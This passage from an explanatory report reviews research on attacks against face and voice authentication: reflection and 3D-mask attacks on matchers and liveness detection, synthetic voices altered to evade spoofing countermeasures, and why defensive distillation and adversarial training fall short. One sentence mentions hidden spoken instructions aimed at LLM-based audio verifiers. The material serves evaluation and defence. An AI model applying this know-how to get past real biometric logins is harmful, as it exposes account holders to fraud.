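In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tested a physical attack that uses a reflection to lay the victim's face over the attacker's. They recorded 100 videos, each with a different person as the attacker, and tested five open matchers. Their headline result is that one matcher, ArcFace, accepted 32.75% of frames as somebody other than the attacker, at a false match rate of 5%. Most of those frames matched an uninvolved third person, which wouldn't help the attacker log in, because a login compares the face only with the account the attacker claims.

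At an FMR of 1%, the results were as follows:

| Matcher | Frames matching the victim | Frames matching a third person | Videos with an accepted frame | FNMR without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 2% | 14.8% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 0.4% | 19% | 3.7% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.5% | 81% | 0% |

None of ArcFace's frames matched the victim, although it looks worst in the video column. The buffalo_l result matters more to a bank because a product that accepts any matching frame would be much easier to fool than the per-frame rate suggests. Only 7.3% of buffalo_l's frames matched the victim, but 27% of videos had at least one frame that did. MagFace did best against the attack but failed to recognise 14.8% of genuine users' faces.

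Fitzsimmons and Czajka also say that the attack gets past PAD, but their results don't show this. The experiment used photos of the attackers' faces on a laptop screen instead of live people, and the three PAD models already failed to detect the screen. They passed 90% to 95% of frames as live without the reflection, and 80% to 96% with the reflection at high strength. For two of the three models, the reflection made the image slightly more likely to be caught.

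The researchers used a screen to make the test easier to repeat, and argue that testing with real people wouldn't have changed their main conclusions. That is plausible for the matchers, but not for PAD, which has to tell a person from a screen. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* also used faces on a screen, so that every test had the same physical noise. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of interference on a camera, but it leaves out the natural movements of a person trying to log in.

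Stronger evidence shows that computed physical attacks can defeat commercial presentation attack detection (PAD). *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called AT3D that uses 3D-printed face coverings. In physical tests, it got past four commercial PAD services, two mobile systems and two access control systems. The survey also notes that flat accessories are easier for PAD to catch and work less well on commercial systems. Without the number of attempts, the AT3D result doesn't show how often these products fail.

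Some attacks on real cameras are designed only for evasion. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes patterns that, when shown on a phone screen, stop a commercial camera from recognising someone, even if the attacker doesn't know how the camera's software works. This is evidence that attacks computed on open models can transfer to closed products through a real camera, but not that the attacker could pass as a particular customer.

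### Do laboratory results overstate the risk?

A vendor can reply, with a good deal of evidence, that its product is much harder to attack than the models in these papers. Many studies use loose thresholds, feed image files directly to the model and leave out PAD. The eight earlier attacks in the joint study almost never got past both PAD and the matcher. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that makeup attacks have been hard to transfer to the real world. The reflection attack rarely made a matcher accept a frame as the intended victim.

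But attackers can adapt to each of these obstacles. Targeting PAD as well as the matcher raised the rate of beating both from about 1% to 27% or more. The attacker that Paik and colleagues studied stayed within a limit of 30 attempts by practising elsewhere, and *Breaking High Confidence* succeeded at strict thresholds. AT3D got a physical object past commercial PAD. None of the success rates above comes from a test that combined a live attacker, PAD, a strict threshold and a limit on attempts, so we can't tell from them how much protection the obstacles provide together. A vendor that claims the real risk is a tenth of the laboratory rate would need its own test to support that number.

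Laboratory tests can also underestimate how often an attack succeeds. The IJCB attackers couldn't adapt to the matchers they faced. The reflection study counted frames with a weak reflection or none, which lowered its success rate per frame. The researchers expect better equipment to improve the attack. If a vendor says a published attack wouldn't work on its product, the most useful response is to have testers try it on the complete product, with a person in front of the camera and time to adjust the attack when it fails.

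## What have attacks on voice authentication shown?

Someone attacking a voice login by phone can call from a computer and feed a fake voice straight into the line, bypassing the microphone. Researchers have tested such attacks on the combinations of models that voice logins use, so some of their results come closer to measuring a break-in rate than most results on faces.

### The verifier and the countermeasure

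A well-protected voice system has two models. The speaker verifier compares a recording with the customer's reference. The spoofing countermeasure, the voice version of presentation attack detection (PAD), is meant to detect whether the speech came from a person or a machine. Vendors usually choose countermeasures that analyse the sound itself, which may catch a fake even if the attacker injects it.

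The oldest threat is replay, in which the attacker plays a recording of the victim. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) dates the first documented replay attack to the 1990s. A system can make replay much harder by asking for a new random phrase at each login. But text-to-speech software can say any phrase in the victim's voice, and voice conversion can make the attacker's own speech sound like the victim's. An attacker can also add a perturbation, a small change to the audio designed to make the system err. The most effective attacks combine a synthetic voice, which fools the verifier, with further changes that fool the countermeasure, which is meant to detect fake speech.

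A verifier by itself gives little protection against synthetic voices. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) describes a verifier with an equal error rate (EER) of 2.5% against impostors using their own voices. Against the most effective synthetic voices, the EER rose to over 50%, which is no better than guessing at random.

A more accurate verifier may accept more synthetic voices. In *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, Kassis and Hengartner (2021) found that the more modern of two verifiers did so. They suggest that a model that is better at recognising the victim's voice is also better at recognising a good copy of it. This is weak evidence because the two verifiers had different training data, but it is another reason not to rely on a low false match rate (FMR).

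### From altered features to working audio

Liu and colleagues published the first adversarial attack on countermeasures in 2019. Kassis and Hengartner explain that the attack changed the features a countermeasure computes from a recording, such as the strength of each frequency over time. A real attacker can't do this because they can only send audio, and the system computes the features itself.

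Kassis and Hengartner repeated the approach on three countermeasures whose internals they knew. At one setting, altered features fooled all three 100% of the time. When they turned the same features back into audio, the success rates were 50%, 59% and 99.8%. Against countermeasures whose internals they didn't know, the best rate was 10.5%, barely above the 8.1% for unaltered fakes. A buyer who sees a test of a voice countermeasure should ask whether the testers sent it audio or only altered features.

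Kassis and Hengartner then developed an attack that changes the audio directly and is meant to fool the countermeasure while preserving the victim's voice. They tested it on 20,000 synthetic recordings. The attacker practised on substitute models that differed from the targets in both design and training data.

Without perturbations, 72% of the recordings fooled the verifier, but only 1.5% to 3.9% fooled both the verifier and a countermeasure. With perturbations, the highest success rates against the three combined systems were 34%, 74% and 94%.

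These were the best results from many combinations of attack method, perturbation size and substitute model. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which combination would work. Against one system, the same method with the same perturbation size succeeded 73.5% of the time with one substitute and 7.6% with another. The headline figure of 94% overstates how often an attacker who has to guess would succeed. But a vendor who tested only one substitute could get a misleadingly low success rate.

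To simulate a telephone attack, the researchers compressed the audio with a codec used for internet calls, sent it between two distant servers and dropped 2% of the data packets. With the largest perturbations, between 10% and 37% of the fakes fooled both models. This experiment also swapped the target and substitute models and added a different verifier, so the drop from 94% to 37% doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated phone line.

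### One attack on fourteen countermeasures

In a later study, *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner tested whether countermeasures share weaknesses. They suspected that many rely on the same few traces of synthetic speech, such as unnatural silences between words. If so, an attacker could remove those traces without knowing which countermeasure a bank uses. Their attack mainly used ordinary sound processing and needed no practice on the target.

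Researchers tested 474 high-quality synthetic recordings on 14 countermeasures and five verifiers. The countermeasures initially missed 2% to 4% of the recordings. After the changes, the most resistant countermeasure missed 12% and the least resistant missed 66%.

One of the verifiers, the commercial service Amazon Connect Voice ID, accepted 69% of the unaltered fakes and 65% of the altered ones. It had no countermeasure at the time. Amazon added one after Kassis and Hengartner reported their findings, but the researchers didn't test it, so these figures don't show how the service performed afterwards.

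The best-known result of the study is a success rate of 99% within six attempts, but nobody observed six attempts in a row. The researchers measured how many recordings fooled a verifier and a countermeasure together, which was 66% for the weakest pair. They then multiplied this by 0.86, because speech recognition software transcribed an average of 86% of the altered recordings the same way as the originals, in a test of only 25 recordings. This gives about 57% for one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in six is

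1 − (1 − 0.57)⁶ ≈ 99%.

Kassis and Hengartner justify this assumption by noting that an attacker can make each fake with different software and different recordings of the victim. That would help, but some voices may be harder to copy, and a countermeasure that catches one fake of a person may be more likely to catch the next. If every attempt against the same person had the same outcome, the success rate after six attempts would still be 57%.

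The 99% also applies only to the weakest systems, as the University of Waterloo acknowledges in *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* For the strongest pair, the same calculation gives about 1.7% for one attempt and 9.6% for six. That pair combined Amazon's verifier with a research countermeasure, so it wasn't a product anyone could buy.

The researchers also sent the recordings over a telephone network. They used the eight countermeasures that still worked on phone audio, without a verifier. The table gives the share of fakes that five of these countermeasures missed:

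| Countermeasure | App, unaltered | App, altered | Phone, unaltered | Phone, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | 1.9% | 65.8% | 11.0% | 32.5% |
| SSNET | 2.7% | 61.8% | 13.8% | 57.5% |
| RES2NET | 3.0% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 30.7% |
| AASIST | 2.3% | 24.9% | 8.7% | 26.5% |
| WAV2VEC | 1.9% | 11.6% | 1.5% | 6.0% |

The phone network halved the attack's success against MCG but nearly doubled it against RES2NET. The attack did better by phone against five of the eight countermeasures. Most of the eight also missed far more unaltered fakes by phone, perhaps because a phone line removes high frequencies that help reveal synthetic speech. WAV2VEC, which was designed for phone audio, was the exception. A vendor's results from an app therefore don't show how well its product protects a call centre.

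A bank employee who listens to the recording of a disputed call may miss many fakes. In a small test, 20 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the speakers were different. They judged the speakers different in 74% of pairs from different people and 18% of pairs from the same person. When a genuine recording was paired with a fake of the same person, they judged the speakers different for 30% of unaltered fakes and 50% of fakes altered to fool the countermeasures. The changes that fooled the countermeasures therefore made the fakes easier for people to notice.

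### ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which teams build countermeasures against voice spoofing. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and first results of the fifth edition. The previous editions used studio-quality recordings of about 100 people, but this one used recordings that nearly 2,000 people made with their own equipment.

Contributors produced 32 attacks, and some contributors tuned their fakes against substitute verifiers and countermeasures. The final test used 16 attacks that were not in the training data. The organisers added perturbations to seven of these using two filters, Malafide, which targets the countermeasure, and Malacopula, which targets the verifier. According to *Malacopula* (2024), the attacker tunes that filter to a particular speaker and type of fake but not to a particular phrase, so asking for a random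 phrase does not defend against it. One type of converted speech was the least effective attack on the organisers' verifier, but it became more dangerous when they added Malacopula.

In the first task, countermeasures had to separate about 139,000 genuine recordings from 542,000 fakes. The two baseline countermeasures, which had performed well in earlier challenges, had EERs of 29% and 36%. The best entry that used only the challenge's training data had an EER of 8.6%. When teams could use outside data, including existing speech models trained on very large collections, the best EER was 2.6%.

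Those figures combine all the attacks. In a later evaluation of the challenge, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that performance fell when fakes included perturbations or when recordings had passed through codecs that use neural networks. A vendor should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of attack. As in the face recognition competition, the organisers did not adapt the attacks to the entries.

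The scores also show why an EER is not enough. To calculate it, the organisers choose the threshold after seeing which recordings are fake. A real system has to fix its threshold in advance. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested each entry at a preset threshold, using a cost that depends on both types of error:

cost = 1.90 × share of genuine speech rejected + share of fakes accepted.

The entry with the 2.6% EER had a cost of 1.00 at this threshold because it accepted every recording, genuine or fake. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, and the threshold was about −0.64. The entry was still good at ranking genuine speech above fakes, and its developers could fix the problem by rescaling its scores, which the challenge encouraged but didn't require. But a customer who installed the entry with that threshold would have had no protection.

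The second task was closer to a login. Entries had to accept the right speaker and reject both strangers and fakes, in a simulated phone call where the attacker injects the audio. Among teams that submitted separate scores from a verifier and a countermeasure, the lowest combined EER was 4.3%. At the thresholds that give this result, a system would reject 4.3% of genuine customers and accept 4.3% of strangers and 4.3% of fakes.

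No bank should use those thresholds, because a 4.3% false match rate is over 400 times the 1 in 10,000 that Temoshok and colleagues allow for other biometrics. The challenge is therefore better evidence of which designs work well than of how secure a finished product would be.

Some newer verifiers use large language models that process audio directly. Kamel and colleagues warn that an attacker might hide spoken instructions in a recording to influence such a model's decision. ASVspoof 5 did not include this attack, so a vendor that uses such a model would need to test for it separately.

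### Why the air is harder than the phone

Kamel and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations work when the attacker has full access to the model but often fail when played over the air. The telephone attacks reach the system differently, so their results don't necessarily contradict this conclusion.

The distortion from a loudspeaker and a room depends on the equipment, the distance and the background noise, so an attacker can't easily predict it. In both telephone studies, the attacker avoided this distortion by sending a digital recording straight into the line. In the 2021 simulation, Kassis and Hengartner also allowed for the codec's effects by passing each fake through it first and computing the perturbation on the output.

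The attacks also started with a synthetic voice that already sounded like the victim, so the recording could still fool the verifier even if the line destroyed part of the perturbation. Many older attacks started with somebody else's voice and relied on the perturbation to make the verifier accept it. Codecs are designed to keep the parts of speech that people can hear. Kassis and Hengartner argue that this helps their perturbations survive, because the perturbations make synthetic speech more like human speech.

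A vendor could therefore reasonably cite the attacks' failures over the air as evidence for a door-entry panel with a built-in microphone, but not for a call centre. Even for the door panel, the finding covers only perturbations. An attacker could still play a good synthetic voice without them, and the vendor would need to show that its countermeasure detects the loudspeaker or the fake. Results from a phone line don't show what happens when an attacker plays a fake through a loudspeaker into an ordinary phone, because both the playback over the air and the phone line then distort the sound. Kassis and Hengartner left that test for future work.

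Kamel and colleagues also cite frauds as evidence that attacks on voice authentication are no longer just theoretical. In 2019, criminals used a synthetic copy of a chief executive's voice to obtain €220,000 from a British energy company. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of several executives. These cases show that synthetic voices can convince people at work, but they are weak evidence of how often such voices get past a login, because the criminals fooled employees and not a voice authentication system.

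### NIST's ban and the case for keeping voice

NIST's July 2025 guidelines, by Temoshok and colleagues, prohibit organisations from using voice comparison for authentication. They apply to US government systems, so private banks can still use it.

The guidelines' general reasons for restricting biometrics, such as their lack of secrecy, apply to faces as well as voices, so they don't explain why the guidelines allow face authentication but ban voice authentication. The experiments suggest some reasons to treat voice more strictly. A caller can use any device, the phone line removes information that countermeasures need, and an attacker can inject a fake without tampering with a banking app.

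People who favour keeping voice authentication point out that it is cheap and convenient. Kamel and colleagues note that it needs only a microphone and describe it as an increasingly important part of logins that combine several checks. It also works for someone calling from a landline, which has no camera or fingerprint reader. Even Kassis, whose attacks helped expose its weaknesses, says in the University of Waterloo article that voice authentication is better than no additional security. Hengartner hopes companies that rely on voice alone will add other checks or use stronger ones.

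This is a reasonable case for using voice as one signal among several, but how useful that signal is depends on what the bank does with it. Suppose a call centre receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use synthetic voices, and its countermeasure misses 2.6% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2.6% of genuine callers. It would catch about 97 fakes but also flag about 2,600 genuine callers. Those false alarms might be acceptable if a flag leads to an extra security question, but not if it locks the customer out.

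The more serious risk is that adding a voice check could make an account easier to break into. Many companies adopt voice to save time, and may let callers with a matching voice skip the security questions. An attacker with a good synthetic voice would then no longer need to know the answers. If a matching voice gives callers no extra access and they still have to complete every other check, adding voice can only make an attack harder.

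## Do defensive distillation and adversarial training make a biometric system robust?

A vendor can respond to attacks like these by changing how it trains its networks. The two best-known methods, defensive distillation and adversarial training, were developed for image classifiers. Defensive distillation stopped the attack algorithms of its day but did not remove the inputs that fool the network. Adversarial training makes small perturbations less effective, but it has made face matchers much less accurate, and it protects less well against attacks unlike those used in training. Some systems also come with a mathematical proof of robustness, which covers every possible attack that changes the input by a very small amount, but no larger changes.

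### How defensive distillation works

The last step in most image classifiers is the softmax, a formula that turns the network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. Defensive distillation uses a softmax with an extra number T, the temperature:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T)).

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and n is the number of classes. An ordinary softmax has T = 1. Suppose a classifier has two classes, with logits of 10 and 0. The probability of the first class is 99.995% at T = 1, 73% at T = 10 and 52% at T = 100. A higher temperature lowers the network's confidence but doesn't change which class is most probable.

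Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, then uses it to label every training image with probabilities instead of a single correct answer. The developer trains a second network of the same design on these "soft labels" at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

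A badly written 7 that looks like a 1 might get the soft label "60% 7, 40% 1". Papernot and colleagues hoped such labels would stop the network from fitting its training data too tightly, so that small changes to an image would affect the output less.

Ordinary distillation, which predates defensive distillation, trains a small network to imitate a large one. A vendor that calls its model "distilled" may only mean that it shrank the network to fit on a phone, which isn't a defence.

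Defensive distillation looked excellent in its first tests. Papernot and colleagues tried to make classifiers mislabel 100 images as each of nine wrong classes by changing up to 112 pixels per image. Distillation at a temperature of T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photos. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

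Defensive distillation also shrank the network's gradient, in some cases by a factor of 10³⁰. The gradient measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and most attack algorithms follow it to find a perturbation. Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients as a sign that the network had become less sensitive. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down depending on the gradient's sign. But both tests used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence.

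### Why the attacks stalled

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a less favorable explanation. During training at a temperature of 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network has to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confident probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. In use, the temperature is 1, so the softmax no longer scales these logits down.

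An invented example shows what this does to an attack. Suppose a vendor distils a presentation attack detection (PAD) network with two classes, live and fake, at T = 100. An attacker presents a mask, and the logit for "fake" is 460 higher than the logit for "live". With two classes, the probability of "live" depends only on this gap, g:

probability of live = 1 / (1 + e^(g/T)).

This is 1 / (1 + e^4.6), or about 1%, at T = 100, and 1 / (1 + e^460), or about 10⁻²⁰⁰, at T = 1. If p is the probability of "live", a small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p)/T per unit, which is about 0.0001 at T = 100 and about 10⁻²⁰⁰ at T = 1. Networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, which can't represent a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient at T = 1 to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then stalls because it has no direction to follow.

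Defensive distillation does not remove the inputs that fool the network. At any temperature, the mask passes as live as soon as a perturbation pushes the gap below zero. To find that perturbation, the attacker can divide the logits by 100 before computing the probabilities, which restores the gradient of 0.0001, or can follow the logits directly. Researchers call this problem gradient masking because the defence only hides the gradient that attack algorithms follow. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that defensive distillation can be seen as an example of it.

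Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T and made two other minor changes to the attack, which raised its success rate against a network distilled at T = 100 from 0.45% to 96.4%. The modified attack changed only 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, but Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

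*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents three stronger attacks, each designed to minimise a different measure of the change to the image. In the paper's tests, all three succeeded 100% of the time against defensively distilled networks, on both digits and small photos.

Distillation did make the attacker change the photos somewhat more. One of the three measures of change was the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. On the small colour photos, the average L2 norm of a successful perturbation rose from 0.33 to 0.60, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the change were spread evenly over the 3,072 values in each photo, it would have grown from about 1.5 to 2.8 grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is too little to stop anyone attacking a login.

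Papernot and colleagues found that higher distillation temperatures gave better protection. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on digits with a stronger attack and found almost no relationship between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the model (a correlation of −0.05). Raising the temperature had only made the older attacks fail more often.

They also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradient. They computed perturbations on an ordinary network, strong enough to fool it by a wide margin, and then tried them on the distilled one. The strongest worked nearly every time. So a vendor can't make this kind of defence secure by keeping its network secret.

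The fast gradient sign method still failed against distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they didn't know why. A vendor that tested only this repaired attack would have concluded that the defence worked. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) notes that some of the researchers who developed defensive distillation later revised it to get around gradient masking. A vendor that relies on the revised version would need to test it with attacks designed for that version.

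### Does distillation even apply to a face matcher?

Papernot and colleagues assumed that the network is a classifier whose last layer is a softmax. A face matcher often has such a layer during training, when it learns to assign each photo to one of the people in the training data. The developer then discards the layer and keeps the part that produces embeddings, so a bank can enrol new customers without retraining the network. *DiffMI* (2025) reports that face services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google widely use embeddings.

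When the developer discards the softmax, they also discard the temperature. An attacker then follows the gradient of the similarity score, which large numbers don't mask in the same way. In the earlier example, a customer's face gave the embedding (0.36, 0.48, 0.8), which had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with her reference. If distillation made every number in the embedding 100 times larger, giving (36, 48, 80), the cosine similarity would still be 0.60 because it depends only on the angle between the embeddings.

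Training on soft labels might still improve the embeddings in some other way, but results on digits and small photos aren't evidence of that. To show that it does, the vendor would have to attack the finished matcher through its similarity score.

Distillation fits PAD and voice countermeasures better, because many of them are classifiers with two outputs. Gradient masking could also mislead a tester most easily in these components. If a vendor reports that standard attacks almost never fool its PAD network, a tester should check whether the gradient is zero before concluding that the network is robust.

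### How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network while training it. For each batch of training images, an attack looks for perturbations that cause errors, and the developer adjusts the network to handle the altered images correctly. In simplified form, Yang and colleagues write the goal for face recognition as

minimise over w: the average over training images of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ].

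Here w is the network's parameters, x is a training image, y is the person it shows and δ is the perturbation. The loss L increases as the network's answer gets worse. The maximum represents an attacker looking for the most harmful perturbation of size ε or less, and the minimum represents the developer looking for parameters that limit the harm.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats the following step:

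new δ = clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of L)).

The sign determines only whether each pixel value goes up or down, α is the step size, and "clip" cuts back any change larger than ε. Yang and colleagues used nine steps of one grey level each and limited the total change to eight, so a pixel with a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Each normal update requires nine of these gradient calculations, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

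Adversarial training exposes the network only to perturbations that the chosen attack finds within a set size limit. It doesn't prepare the network for larger changes, printed glasses or a deepfake. The attack is also designed to make the network mislabel people in the training data, whereas an intruder wants to match a customer who isn't in that data. Some protection may carry over, but a tester has to measure how much.

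### What RobFR found

RobFR, a 2020 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, was the broadest early test of these defences on face matchers. It covered 15 ordinary models, nine models with defences and two commercial services. Three of the defences altered the image before passing it to an ordinary matcher, using JPEG compression, a reduction in colour levels, or random resizing and padding. The other six were forms of adversarial training.

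The researchers had full access to each model and looked for the smallest change that achieved impersonation. The table gives the median result in grey levels. The attack in the third column limits the largest change to any one value, as the adversarial training did. The last column is for the Carlini and Wagner attack, as rewritten for embeddings by Yang and colleagues, and gives the change averaged over the whole image (the root mean square).

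| Model | Accuracy on clean photos | Change needed, largest per value | Change needed, averaged over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary models | 98.2–99.7% | 0.8–1.4 | 0.4–0.7 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 91.3% | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| TRADES, a variant | 91.0% | 10.3 | 2.5 |
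| Adversarial training with four face-specific losses | 85.0–88.9% | 10.0–12.7 | 1.9–2.4 |

Adversarial training made the model harder to attack. Under the measure of change used in training, the attacker needed a change about ten times as large as against a typical ordinary model. Under the other measure, the change had to be only about four times as large, so part of the protection depended on the attacker using the same measure as the training.

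The medians also show that this means little at a login. A median of 10.2 means that half the attacks succeeded with changes of about ten grey levels or less, and an attacker with a stolen phone has no reason to keep the changes that small.

The accuracy figures come from a standard test with 6,000 pairs of photos, half of them showing the same person. An accuracy of 99.7% means 18 wrong decisions, 91.3% means 522, and 85.0% means 900. Each model was scored at the threshold that maximized its accuracy. A bank that needs a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 would have to set a much stricter threshold, and could reject an unacceptable share of its customers. A vendor that advertises adversarial training should therefore report the false non-match rate (FNMR) of the hardened network, not an earlier version, at the threshold used in the product it sells.

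Random resizing and padding seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, with nearly as much protection in the last column and almost no loss of accuracy. There is good reason to doubt this, because an attacker who knew about the defence would average over the random choices, and the attacks that Yang and colleagues describe don't. The randomness may have made the gradient less useful without removing the inputs that fool the matcher. The evidence against JPEG compression is clearer. It more than doubled the change needed in the third column for most models, but in the last column it was no better than the best ordinary models.

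Among the ordinary models, more accurate matchers weren't generally more robust, and the network's architecture affected robustness more than the loss function did. Lightweight networks, such as those designed for phones, were easier to attack than larger ones. If a vendor tests a large network on its server but ships a small one in its app, the results therefore don't establish how well the app resists attack.

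Yang and colleagues attacked the commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent, with perturbations computed on four open models. Microsoft's service failed in 65.0% of impersonation attempts and 76.7% of evasion attempts. Tencent's failed less often, but the researchers still did not consider it reliable. They chose each service's threshold to maximize accuracy on the standard test, so a customer with a stricter threshold might have had fewer failures. Either company may have replaced its model since.

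### Adversarial training for voice countermeasures

Adversarial training looked cheaper for countermeasures, which only have to separate genuine speech from fakes. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*, tested it on two networks based on entries to the 2019 ASVspoof challenge:

| Accuracy | SENet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings, ordinary training | 99.97% | 99.99% |
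| Under attack, ordinary training | 48.32% | 37.06% |
| Under attack, with a mean filter | 82.39% | 93.95% |
| Clean recordings, adversarial training | 99.75% | 99.99% |
| Under attack, adversarial training | 92.40% | 98.60% |

The mean filter smooths the input by replacing each value with the average of its neighbours. It needs no retraining and seems to provide much of the protection. But Wu and colleagues explain its success by assuming that the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who knew about the filter could include it when calculating the perturbation, as attackers on face matchers did with alignment.

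The adversarial training results have a different weakness. Wu and colleagues used PGD to both train and test the networks. They also tested on fakes from the same speech generators as the training data, so that the two sets would be similar. The test therefore shows that the networks could handle new examples of the attack and the kinds of fakes they were trained on, which is the easiest version of the problem.

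The attacker also changed the features that the countermeasure computes from a recording, rather than the recording itself. Kassis and Hengartner later found that such changes can lose much of their effect when converted back into audio, so in this respect the test was harsher than a real attack. But their own attack mainly used ordinary sound processing and didn't have to stay within a small limit around the original recording. A network trained only on small perturbations hasn't been trained on changes like these.

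Adding more defences didn't always help. A mean filter slightly improved the adversarially trained networks, but a Gaussian filter, which gives nearby values more weight, cut SENet's accuracy under attack from 92.40% to 83.72%, and VGG's from 98.60% to 87.22%. A vendor therefore can't assume that the benefits of separate defences add up without testing them together.

### Newer results on embeddings

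An adversarially trained matcher came last in the 2025 face recognition competition. Its equal error rate (EER) on clean photos was 39.24%, compared with 4.11% for the winner. Tremoço and colleagues report that about 47% of impersonation attempts against it succeeded.

The 47% attack success rate probably has more to do with poor accuracy than with a failure to resist attacks. At the EER threshold, the matcher would accept 39% of strangers who made no changes to their photos. If the organisers measured attack success near that threshold, the attacks added only about eight percentage points. For the winner, they added two or 16 points, depending on the attack. The trained matcher may therefore have been fairly stable under attack, but it was too inaccurate for any login to use.

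The same entry resisted some attacks much better than others. Evasion attacks that followed a gradient succeeded against it about 41% of the time, while corrupting the most significant bits of the pixel values, which requires no gradient, succeeded 95% of the time. A grid of black lines succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 71% to 73% against the other entries. One team's entry is weak evidence about adversarial training in general, and Tremoço and colleagues say that its success depends heavily on how a developer implements it.

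Kilany and Mahfouz reach a more favourable conclusion in their 2026 survey. They report that adversarial training has notably improved the robustness of matchers such as ArcFace and CosFace, though it often reduces accuracy because it distorts the embedding space. A plausible reason for the lower accuracy is that the training teaches the network to ignore fine details that an attacker could change, and some of those details are needed to tell similar people apart.

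According to the survey, newer variants lose less accuracy. Some developers leave the matcher unchanged and put a separate module, such as FaceGuard, in front of it to detect perturbations and try to remove them. That avoids distorting the embeddings, but the module has to detect the attack, and Kilany and Mahfouz warn that such modules can fit too closely to particular attacks.

Given these developments, it is reasonable to expect hardening to reduce accuracy less today than RobFR found. But a vendor can't rely on the survey's general conclusion for its own product, because the loss of accuracy depends on the network, the training data and the attacks used. The vendor has to compare the hardened matcher with the unhardened one at the same FMR, including at least some attacks not used in training.

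### What a proof of robustness covers

Tests only show which attacks failed, but a proof can establish that no change to an input up to a certain size will alter the system's answer, including changes nobody has tried. Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain such a proof. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the classifier's most frequent answer. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) applied this method to voices.

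No change with an L2 norm below the following radius can alter the answer:

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common answer when the system adds noise, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the calculation uses a lower bound for p₁ and an upper bound for p₂, since nobody knows the exact values.

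Suppose an image has values from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.25, and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

radius = 0.125 × 4.652 ≈ 0.58.

A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size for face matchers, contains 37,632 values. An attacker who stayed within the L2 radius of 0.58 and spread the change evenly could move each value by 0.58 / √37,632, or about 0.003, which is roughly three quarters of one grey level. RobFR's adversarial training allows each value to change by up to eight grey levels. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 norm of about 6.1, roughly ten times the radius.

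An attacker can also concentrate the change. If a pair of glasses covered 6% of the image, the proof would allow for a change of about three grey levels within that area. A printed pattern changes the colours far more. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes a query attack that succeeded with changes whose average L2 norm was as high as 9, which the researchers consider far above the usual limits for perturbations.

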